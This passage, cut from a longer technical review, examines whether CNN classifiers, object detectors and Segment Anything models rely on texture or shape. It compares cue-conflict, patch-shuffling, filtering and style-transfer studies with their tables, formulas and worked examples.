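for every pair of features. The sum runs over all positions, so $G$ records which features occur together and discards where they occur. The algorithm changes the pixels of a new image until its $G$ resembles that of the elephant skin, while its features at each position stay close to those of the cat.

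With five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, this produced 1,280 images. In 80 of them both cues came from the same category, and the comparison leaves those out. The whole study had 97 observers in nine experiments, and ten of them took the main cue-conflict test. They saw each image for less than a third of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same images. The measure is shape bias,

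$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks chose texture more often than shape, though AlexNet, the oldest, did so by a small margin. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a similar bias. Geirhos and colleagues told ten other human observers to ignore shape and click on the category of the texture, but these observers still showed a substantial shape bias.

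The researchers also made conflicting images without style transfer. They cut the outline of one object out of a photograph of another object's texture and placed it on a white background. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers found the images harder to interpret because outline and texture are less clearly distinct in them, but the weaker effect suggests that part of the bias in the main test came from how style transfer combines two images.

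### Classifying from small patches

If texture is enough to recognise most objects, a network that processes an image only in small pieces should do well. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the last layer then receives input from a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, in an image 224 pixels wide.

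A BagNet computes evidence for every class from each small square and averages it over all $N$ squares:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} e_c(p)$$

Here $e_c(p)$ is the evidence for class $c$ from the square at position $p$, and $s_c$ is the raw score. The average ignores where the squares lie. Brendel and Bethge write that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. Similarly, a jumper with forty giraffe patches could supply a good deal of evidence for a giraffe.

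The BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet test images when it used squares 17 pixels wide, about as often as AlexNet. With squares 33 pixels wide, it did so for 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, reaches 92.9%, about five percentage points more.

Small squares can also contain local shapes or small scenes, however. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the squares with the most evidence for each class, they found that the BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and grooms by the transition from suit to neck. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, fingers in front of a greenish background served as evidence. Small details also caused errors. Letters on a miniskirt led the 33-pixel BagNet to label the image "book jacket", and VGG-16 made the same mistake.

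BagNets can work this way, but that does not prove that ordinary CNNs do. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge rearranged test images with an algorithm that preserves the feature statistics in $G$ but not the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the rearranged images hard to recognise. However, the algorithm matches the hidden-layer features of a CNN, so it may preserve just what a network like VGG-16 uses, including small contours. It is also known to work poorly with ResNets.

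A second test works for any network. The researchers covered separate squares of an image, first one at a time and then all at once, and compared the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. In a BagNet the two are equal, because each square contributes independently. In VGG-16 they were nearly equal for squares more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, showed stronger interactions between distant parts, which means they combine information across the image in a way that a BagNet cannot.

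### Training on images with the wrong texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the ImageNet task was the cause, since a network can do well on it without learning outlines if small patches are enough to predict the label. They therefore made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't help predict the label. They gave each photograph the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept its original label, so a photograph labelled "lemur" might have the brushwork of a seascape.

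A faster form of style transfer made this feasible for more than a million images. For each feature map $x$ of the photograph and the matching map $y$ of the painting, it computes

$$x' = s(y)\,\frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} + m(y)$$

where $m$ is the mean over all positions and $s$ the standard deviation. The new map has the painting's average and spread, but its high and low values stay where the photograph had them. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into an image. Using a different algorithm from the one behind the test images also meant that a network could not do well on the test merely by getting used to one kind of artefact.

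After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the low figure had come from the training images and was not built into the network. BagNets could not make the same switch, as these shares of images with the correct label among the top five show:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
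|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 14 points and the BagNet with the smallest squares lost 60. Painting over the textures therefore removed most of the local information, but ResNet-50 could replace much of it with longer-range features once training required it.

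The network trained only on stylised images labelled 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with its first choice, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both stylised images and ImageNet, and then again on ImageNet alone, gave 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also tried these networks as detector backbones, which a later section covers.

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal et al., 2021) estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and how many encode texture. The study gave photographs new textures and formed two kinds of pairs, either one photograph in two textures or two different photographs in the same texture. If a unit's values correlate across pairs that share only a shape, the unit carries information about shape. The standard network had an estimated 349 shape units and 692 texture units, while a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet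 had 536 and 477. A network trained on both sets and then on ImageNet alone had 376 and 640, so the final training on ImageNet seems to have undone most of the shift towards shape.

These counts are rough, because the same method assigns 276 shape units to the BagNet with 9-pixel squares, which cannot detect an outline at all. Much of the 349 may therefore reflect the method's baseline. Islam and colleagues also tried to recover objects' silhouettes from the features of a network trained on stylised images. For one image that the network correctly labelled "bird", they recovered only part of the bird's silhouette, so a high shape bias does not mean that a network represents the whole outline.

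### Objections to cue conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. First, the "texture" that style transfer adds also contains colour and pieces of contour. One of their examples, a boat with the texture of chairs, still contains recognisable parts of chairs. This was likely from the start, because the test used rows of bottles as a bottle texture. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that a single bottle is a shape and only many bottles together form a texture.

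Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN that adds up local evidence over all positions will collect more evidence for the texture, even if it has no inherent preference for texture. This may explain the weaker bias on the cut-out silhouettes, whose backgrounds were white.

Third, the icons that observers clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards answering by shape. The control in which people tried to answer by texture doesn't rule this out, because the response screen still showed icons.

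Of the three, the second matters most for clothing, because a jumper's pattern covers only part of a person and none of the background. The cue-conflict images thus give texture an advantage it wouldn't have in a photograph of someone in a giraffe-print jumper, unless the detector is scoring a region that the jumper nearly fills.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. If a network depends on a cue, its accuracy should drop when that cue is suppressed.

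To suppress shape, the researchers cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, destroys the object's layout but leaves many parts whole, which they call suppressing global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through the parts, which they call suppressing local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations and keeps strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

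The test set had 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. Twenty people chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, 83% without global shape and only 28% without local shape. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

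The gap between 80% and 28% is large, but the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photographs, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left 18% of the shape. Their shape measure compares edges at the same position before and after, so shuffling scores low partly because it moves edges. Still, a network would probably do worse after losing most of one cue than after losing half of another.

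The choice of photographs also favoured the network, because most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. When Burgert and colleagues extended the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy that remained after filtering fell from 80% to 62%. Texture therefore mattered more in this broader test than the original 80% suggests. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more, leaving 24%, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

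Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet. To check their effect, the researchers drew only those edges, as lines, over the unshuffled image. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffled squares. At this grid size, the lines therefore account for roughly half of the damage, and breaking up the object presumably accounts for the rest. The check did not include the 6-by-6 grid used in the main test.

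The rule for counting an answer as correct made less difference. In the main test an answer counted only if its category had a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36% and its score without fine texture from 80% to 84%.

### Would the filter remove a zebra's stripes?

The filter's effect depends on the size and contrast of a pattern. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

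$$\hat{I}(p) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{q} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert I(p)-I(q)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right) I(q)$$

$I(q)$ is the colour of pixel $q$, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The first factor gives less weight to distant pixels, and the second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour. Burgert and colleagues used a neighbourhood 12 pixels across, with $\sigma_s = 75$ and $\sigma_c = 170$.

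A dark stripe might have a value of 30 in each colour channel and the light stripe next to it a value of 220. If the program measures colour difference as a straight-line distance, a neighbouring pixel across the border has a weight of about 0.15, while one in the same stripe has a weight of nearly 1. A dark pixel right at the border, with half its neighbours on each side, changes from 30 to about 55, and a light one changes from 220 to about 195. Pixels more than six pixels from a border don't change. Even stripes three pixels wide would keep roughly three quarters of their contrast.

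Two neighbouring stitches in the same knitted patch that differ by only 20 in each channel have a weight of 0.98, so the filter averages them almost completely and the stitches disappear. Brown differs less from cream than black does from white, so the borders of giraffe patches would soften more than black-and-white borders but less than the stitches. The middle of any patch much wider than 12 pixels would stay as it was.

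The filter would therefore remove hair, grain and stitches but leave a zebra's stripes largely in place. This is inferred from the formula using invented pixel values, not measured on photographs of zebras. It implies that the 80% figure concerns fine texture and gives little information about how a network would perform without stripes or patches.

In the same paper, Burgert and colleagues list zebra among the ImageNet classes with unusually low reliance on local shape, along with corn, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which fits this inference. Shuffling squares of 37 pixels breaks up a zebra's head and legs, but most squares cut from its body still contain stripes. The network can evidently recognise many zebras from the shuffled image.

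### Showing each cue by itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. Agreement between observers was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People may therefore have preferred shape in the original experiment partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

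The scoring has problems too. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The usual scoring also considers only a few preselected classes. When Kim and colleagues counted a network's top prediction among all 1,000 classes, CNNs predicted the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

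Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and honeycomb. For the shape classes, the researchers reduced each object to white contours on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

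For each image, the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all classes. If the correct labels for three images come first, second and hundredth, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Kim and colleagues call this average shape sensitivity or texture sensitivity, depending on the cue.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.72 |
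| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

By this measure, ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture, although its shape bias is only 22% when the two cues conflict. Among the CNNs in the study, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. This fits the way BagNets work, but other differences between the networks could also contribute.

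The separate scores also show that a network's shape bias can rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures. Adversarial training teaches networks to withstand tiny computed changes to their input. Networks trained this way score as strongly shape-biased on cue conflict, but on REFINED-BIAS, one of the most strongly trained had a shape sensitivity of 0.43, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.56.

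REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different object classes, so a comparison between them depends on which classes the researchers picked. When they used classes with less distinctive cues, most of the differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant. They also validated the benchmark by checking that it registers more shape preference after training methods that should increase it, which is partly circular because the tests are supposed to establish what those methods do. None of the images contains competing shape and texture cues, so the scores cannot be used to predict which cue a network would rely on in a picture of a person in a patterned jumper.

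### Newer classifiers

The basic ResNet-50 in the suppression test trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, with images varied only by random cropping and mirroring. Burgert and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-50 that trained for 600 passes with much stronger variations, including blending two photographs and erasing random rectangles. They also tested later CNNs and several transformers, including CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept.

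| | No global shape | No local shape | No fine texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
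| CLIP (transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

With better training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its performance without local shape, up from 28% and nearly as much as ConvNeXtV2 and ViT. The basic network's weakness is therefore largely due to its training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) had reached a similar view using cue conflict in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary of that paper, texture bias comes mainly from the training objective and the variations applied to training images, and variations such as blurring raised shape bias more than changes of architecture did.

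Training isn't the whole explanation, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had long, modern training and kept only 24% and 22% without local shape. MobileNetV3, a small network, depended more on fine texture than any other network in the test.

Some of the improvement may come from resistance to the test's side effects. When the researchers drew only the lines of an 8-by-8 grid over an image, ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91, against 0.54 for the basic ResNet-50. When they shuffled the squares of the same grid, ConvNeXtV2's score fell to 0.35. ConvNeXtV2 is thus much less disturbed by artificial edges than ResNet-50, which would help it in the 6-by-6 test regardless of how much it uses shape. Burgert and colleagues also point out that blotting out rectangles during training resembles shuffling squares, so a network trained this way may have had something like practice for the test.

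Kim and colleagues also found that newer networks are more sensitive to shape. Shape sensitivity was 0.56 for ResNet-50, 0.72 for a ViT, 0.80 for a Swin transformer and 0.89 for CMT, which combines convolutions with attention. But texture sensitivity was also higher in the newer networks, at 0.64, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively, compared with 0.57 for ResNet-50. One modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's scores to 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture. A network that has become better at recognising people by their shape may therefore also have become better at recognising a giraffe's coat, and a person in a giraffe-print jumper could still be labelled both "person" and "giraffe".

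### Do the findings contradict each other?

One paper's title says that CNNs are biased towards texture and the other's that they are not. Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish preferring texture when it conflicts with shape from needing texture to recognise an object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier adds 3 to a class's raw score for the right shape and 4 for the right texture. A normal photograph of a zebra gives "zebra" a score of 7. Removing the texture lowers that to 3, but every other class scores 0, so the classifier doesn't need texture to label ordinary photographs correctly. Yet a horse with zebra stripes scores 3 for "horse" and 4 for "zebra", so the classifier answers "zebra", and it will follow texture in the same way whenever texture and shape conflict.

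This explains how ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 22% and keep 80% of its accuracy after filtering. It doesn't explain why the network keeps only 28% after shuffling. In the example, a zebra without its shape would still score 4 and be labelled correctly, but the real network mostly fails when shuffling destroys local shape, even though the material inside each square is intact.

Contours a few dozen pixels across could account for both results. Style transfer copies such contours along with the texture, as the chair parts in the boat image show. The bilateral filter preserves them, but shuffling cuts them apart. When the corner of a 33-pixel window lies in a 37-pixel square, only 25 of its 1,369 possible positions keep the whole window inside the square, so shuffling breaks up nearly everything that a BagNet with 33-pixel squares would use. The 28% is therefore compatible with the BagNet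 results. Both suggest that much of the evidence is local, and the disagreement is over whether to call it texture.

The definitions of texture differ. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, which includes a wall of bottles and a giraffe's hide. Kim and colleagues define it as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, which also covers the hide. Burgert and colleagues also mention repetitive patterns in their definition, but their filter mainly removes fine detail. A brown patch 20 pixels wide counts as texture under the first two definitions, but in the suppression test it remains when texture is removed and is damaged when local shape is removed.

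For a patterned jumper, the name matters little because the knitted patches are the same under either description. How strongly a network weighs the outline matters more, but the evidence on that is weaker. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without global shape, but squares of 75 pixels can hold a whole head, and people kept 97%. Neither result shows what a network does when a person's outline is complete but the pattern is wrong.

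In cue-conflict images, shape and texture indicate different objects, but the texture covers the entire image. A person in a patterned jumper still has a face, hands and legs that offer local evidence for "person". The cut-out silhouettes, which have texture inside the outline and none around it, are closer to a clothed figure, and the CNNs' bias towards texture was weaker on those.

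## Do detectors rely on texture as image classifiers do?

The experiments in the last section tested classifiers, and detectors could behave differently. Unlike classifier training, detector training penalises badly placed boxes as well as wrong labels, and a good box fits the object's outline. For a giraffe, the box's top edge sits at the horns and its bottom edge at the hooves, wherever the patches are. Many detectors are also trained to treat a region containing only part of the flank as background. Both pressures should make outlines more useful. But many detectors start from a classifier's backbone, and if small pieces of hide already predict "giraffe" well, further training may leave those features in place.

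### Photographs chosen for their errors

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that detectors are overly sensitive to local texture. Their dataset, NAO, contains 7,934 unedited photographs on which a detector made confident mistakes.

To find them, the researchers ran EfficientDet-D7, a one-stage detector trained on COCO, on photographs from Open Images, which has about 1.9 million images with boxes for 600 classes. They looked for predictions with a score above 0.8 that either matched no annotated box at an IoU of 0.5 or matched a box of a different class. This produced 43,860 candidate images. Open Images does not mark every object, so many of these errors could have come from the annotations. Five people checked each image, and the researchers dropped images with wrong annotations, poor boxes, or objects that were blurred, partly hidden or shown only as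 depictions. About 18% of the candidates remained, and annotators then marked every object in them that belonged to one of COCO's 80 classes.

If the detector processed the whole collection, these confirmed errors occurred in about 0.4% of the photographs. NAO is a set of rare failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a detector fails on ordinary pictures.

The errors include a tiger labelled "zebra", a shark labelled "aeroplane", a rhinoceros labelled "elephant" and a coin labelled "clock". None of these four objects has a COCO class, so the only correct output was no box. COCO does have "cat", which fits a tiger's build better than "zebra", so the detector probably relied more on the stripes than on the outline. The other examples are less clear. Coins and clocks are both round, and Lau and colleagues note that sharks and aeroplanes have a similar overall shape.

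The seven detectors tested on NAO were all trained on COCO. The last column excludes boxes on objects that have no COCO class, so boxes on the tiger and the shark don't count as errors there.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on NAO | mAP on NAO, COCO classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
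| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7's mAP falls from 53.4 on COCO to 13.6 on NAO, but the way the images were selected guaranteed a low score. D7 had produced at least one wrong box with a score above 0.8 on every image, and such boxes rank ahead of many correct ones when mAP is computed. The smaller EfficientDet-D4 scores 4.1 points lower than D7 on COCO but 1.4 points higher on NAO, presumably because the images were not selected for D4's mistakes. D7's drop is also about a third smaller in the last column.

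Selection does not explain the whole drop, because scores also fell for the other six detectors, which had no part in choosing the images. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones, and point to Faster R-CNN, which lost only 36% of its score. In the last column, it scores slightly higher than on COCO. However, this version was already weak on COCO, scoring about half as high as the Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues retrained.

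The shared failures may also come from shared training data. NAO photographs clustered in regions of feature space where COCO has few examples. For example, COCO has no "fish" class and therefore few underwater pictures. A detector trained on hardly any photographs of fish might call a fish a bird whether it relies on texture or on shape.

### Three probes of the cause

Lau and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out which parts of an image the detectors use. In the first, they swapped a random patch in each box that EfficientDet-D7 predicted with another patch from the same box. They made three swaps per image, repeated the procedure ten times and recorded how much the score changed. On average the score changed only modestly, and the detector still labelled the shark as an aeroplane. They took this to confirm a texture bias, since the swaps distort the object's shape but leave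 its local texture intact.

Three swaps move at most six patches. If each patch covered a sixteenth of the box, at least ten sixteenths of the picture would stay in place, along with much of the outline. By contrast, Burgert and colleagues shuffled every square of an image in their tests of classifiers. A patch also carries local shape, so if a swap moves the shark's fin in one piece, a detector that depends on fin-shaped contours can still find it. This matters because the basic ResNet-50 in the classifier tests depended heavily on local shape.

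The score is not very sensitive to changes in evidence when it is close to 1. With a sigmoid, a drop in the raw score from 6 to 3 lowers the final score only from 0.998 to 0.95. NAO consists of confident predictions, so a swap could remove a lot of evidence without changing the score much.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a Mask R-CNN to outline the object it detected most confidently in each image, then pasted that object onto six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The scores again changed little. Lau and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity, since a detector that took the underwater background into account could have given "aeroplane" a lower score.

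For the third experiment they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a class score among the pixels of the image. It starts from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, and blends it step by step into the real image $x$. At each step it measures how much a small change in pixel $i$ would change the score $F$, and it adds up the results:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

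Suppose a detector's score were three times the brightness of a pixel on the jumper plus the brightness of a pixel on the street. If both pixels went from 0 to 1, the jumper pixel would contribute 3 and the street pixel 1, so 75% of the total would lie on the jumper. In 1,000 random images, most of the evidence for EfficientDet-D4's detections lay inside the predicted box for most classes. For a ceiling fan labelled "aeroplane", the evidence lay on the blades, not on the lamps in the middle.

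The second and third experiments are reasonable evidence that these detectors label an object mainly from the object itself. These experiments cannot separate the effect of texture from that of shape, because a tiger's stripes and its outline both lie inside the box. Only the patch swaps provide evidence for separating the two, and they do not distinguish texture from local shape. Each experiment also used a different detector, so no single model was tested in all three.

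### Changing the texture and keeping the outline

A better test is to change an object's surface without changing its outline. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, did this for every object in COCO's 5,000 validation images. They used the annotated outlines to apply style transfer to one object at a time, left the background unchanged, and compared the outputs of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN before and after.

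The score for the object's original label fell at all object sizes, most of all for large objects, and it fell slightly less in Faster R-CNN than in RetinaNet. The position of the box hardly changed. Its overlap with the annotated box improved slightly, perhaps because the new texture made the object's border sharper. So the label depended on the surface much more than the box did. This fits the idea that training on box positions teaches a detector to use outlines, though mainly for placing the box.

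Their other experiments support this. The researchers generated images by changing pixels until a detector gave a chosen output. Specifying only the class filled the image with disconnected parts of the object, while specifying only the box for a bird produced a blob with the rough form of a body and a beak. On real photographs, methods that trace an output back to image regions highlighted heads and hair for the label, and borders and corners for the box.

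Cao and Johnson divided objects into five sizes, from 32 by 32 pixels to 512 by 512. In the artificial images, small objects had clear outlines and plausible surroundings, while the largest broke up into parts and textures. A woman in a printed jumper who is 500 pixels tall and 150 wide covers 75,000 pixels, a little more than the fourth size (256 by 256). If the same is true of people, the print would affect her label more when she stands near the camera than when she is far down the street. One reason is that the jumper on a person 40 pixels tall covers too few pixels to show a pattern.

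Style transfer adds more than texture, as it does in the tests of classifiers, so part of the drop may come from the surface looking unnatural. Cao and Johnson measured how far the correct label fell, but not which label replaced it. Their result makes it plausible that a giraffe print lowers the score for "person", but doesn't show that it raises the score for "giraffe".

They also checked how far the detectors use the same features by testing each detector on images computed for another. On images made for RetinaNet, RetinaNet had an average precision of 91.6 and Faster R-CNN only 59.4. On images made for Faster R-CNN, Faster R-CNN scored 94.8 and RetinaNet 74.6. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which are closely related, did much better on each other's images, both scoring about 86. Some of the features a detector uses are therefore specific to its design, which is another reason not to combine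 Lau and colleagues' three experiments as if they had tested one model.

Earlier studies suggested that texture matters little to detectors. *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models* (2014) cites previous work using hand-designed edge features, where detectors trained on plain grey computer models against white did as well as those trained on realistic renderings. *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015) applied the same idea to CNN features and tested the detectors on real photographs. It concludes that the network had learned to ignore the colour and texture of objects and backgrounds. However, the best results came from renderings with realistic object textures and no colour in the background. This supports the conclusion about background colour but, if anything, counts against the one about object texture.

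### Does the rest of the picture matter?

Lau and colleagues' finding that backgrounds hardly matter seems to conflict with an earlier study. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another at many positions. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, a version of Faster R-CNN, the strongest of their detectors, missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in one. The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector no longer detected a cup and some books, and it changed a chair's label to couch.

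To measure how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. For each position they paired the old boxes with new boxes of the same class and computed

$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of all pairs}}{\text{number of boxes, old or new, whichever is larger}}$$

without counting a box for the pasted object itself. They called a position affected if $S$ fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this happened in 20.6% of positions. Many of those were cases where the pasted object simply covered something. When the researchers counted only positions where it covered none of the original boxes, 4.5% were affected.

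That threshold is lenient. If one of four boxes disappears and the other three stay exactly as they were, $S$ is 0.75 and the position does not count as affected. At a threshold of 0.95, which would catch this case, 9.0% of the positions without overlap were affected, but this figure also includes positions where boxes only shifted slightly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. Pasting an object into a photograph leaves abrupt edges that natural photographs don't have. Non-maximum suppression can also spread a change from one detection to another. If the pasted object hides a cup, for example, a box that the cup's box had suppressed may reappear. They think the main cause is what they call feature interference. A detector computes an object's label from a rectangle, which always includes some pixels that don't belong to the object, and the detector's large receptive fields bring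 in more from outside the rectangle.

YOLOv3 labelled a half-hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. Also blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The zebra label thus depended on something next to the cat in the same box. This is a single example, but any pattern that shares a box with a person, including one on a wall behind her, could have the same effect.

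The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lau and colleagues averaged the change in score for the most confident object in each image, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues compared complete sets of boxes. Suppose a pasted elephant lowers a cup's score from 0.52 to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the cup loses its box. The second method would count this as a missing object, and the first as a score change of 0.04. The new backgrounds were also scenes in which Mask R-CNN had found no objects, so they were less likely to interfere than an elephant. Both results are compatible with surroundings having little effect on most confident detections but occasionally moving a weak one across the threshold.

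The two studies reach different conclusions about context. Lau and colleagues write that the model doesn't use the background when it detects an object, but a small average change isn't enough to establish that. Cao and Johnson found signs of learned context. When they computed images to contain one object of a chosen class, other objects also appeared. People appeared near more than 20% of beds, and surfboards tended to appear below people. This shows that the detectors had learned which things occur together, but not how much a label depends on it. The artificial images suggest that context matters most for small objects, and Lau and colleagues may well have left out many of these by choosing the object detected with the most confidence in each image.

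### Segment Anything

Segmentation models trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box around it. Meta trained its Segment Anything Model (SAM) on more than a billion outlines in 11 million images. A user marks a point or a box, and SAM returns the outline of whatever is there, without a class label. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether SAM relies on shape or texture, even though training on outlines might be expected to favor shape.

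Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, report that SAM is strongly biased towards texture. They filled the silhouette of a bear with one pattern and its surroundings with another, such as stripes and a chequerboard, and then blended in the outline of a cat. In most of their examples, SAM traced the bear-shaped region rather than the cat. Their evidence is a handful of pictures, without statistics. Because the bear also has a shape, the test compares two ways of marking a border (a change of pattern and a drawn contour) more than it compares texture with shape.

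Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025), in *TextureSAM*, find a bias towards shape in SAM 2, the successor to SAM. They tested it on 256 photographs in which annotators had marked the borders between textures. SAM 2 tended to break a textured area into its elements, as if outlining each pebble instead of the gravel. Its mean IoU with the annotated areas was 0.26. Further training on images whose objects had been given new textures raised this to 0.47. But when the researchers merged the pieces before scoring and gave both models the same settings, both reached 0.75. SAM 2 could therefore find the textured areas, and differed from the retrained model mainly in how finely it divided them. The conference version, *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (2026), keeps the claim of a shape bias.

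A larger study, *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Konz and colleagues, 2024), found evidence of reliance on texture. It measured how easily a simple classifier could distinguish an object's surface from the area just outside its border. The harder this was, the less accurately SAM and two of its successors traced the object, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 on real images. The researchers also pasted objects back into their original scenes with new textures, and SAM's accuracy fell as the contrast between object and background decreased. Models trained from scratch, including a Mask R-CNN, degraded less sharply, so the weakness may not extend to ordinary detectors.

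These studies use "bias" to mean different things. Their results can all be true, because a model can use a change of texture to find a border and still split a textured area into pieces. None of the results concerns how a model chooses a label. SAM doesn't assign labels, so it can't misclassify the woman in the patched jumper as a giraffe, though it might outline the jumper separately from her.

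### Recent tests of detectors

Semantic segmentation networks, which give every pixel a class label, are closer to detectors in this respect. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, 2025) extracts shape and texture from images without style transfer and uses them to measure bias in segmentation networks trained on street scenes and other everyday photographs. Heinert describes this as the first study of these networks' biases.

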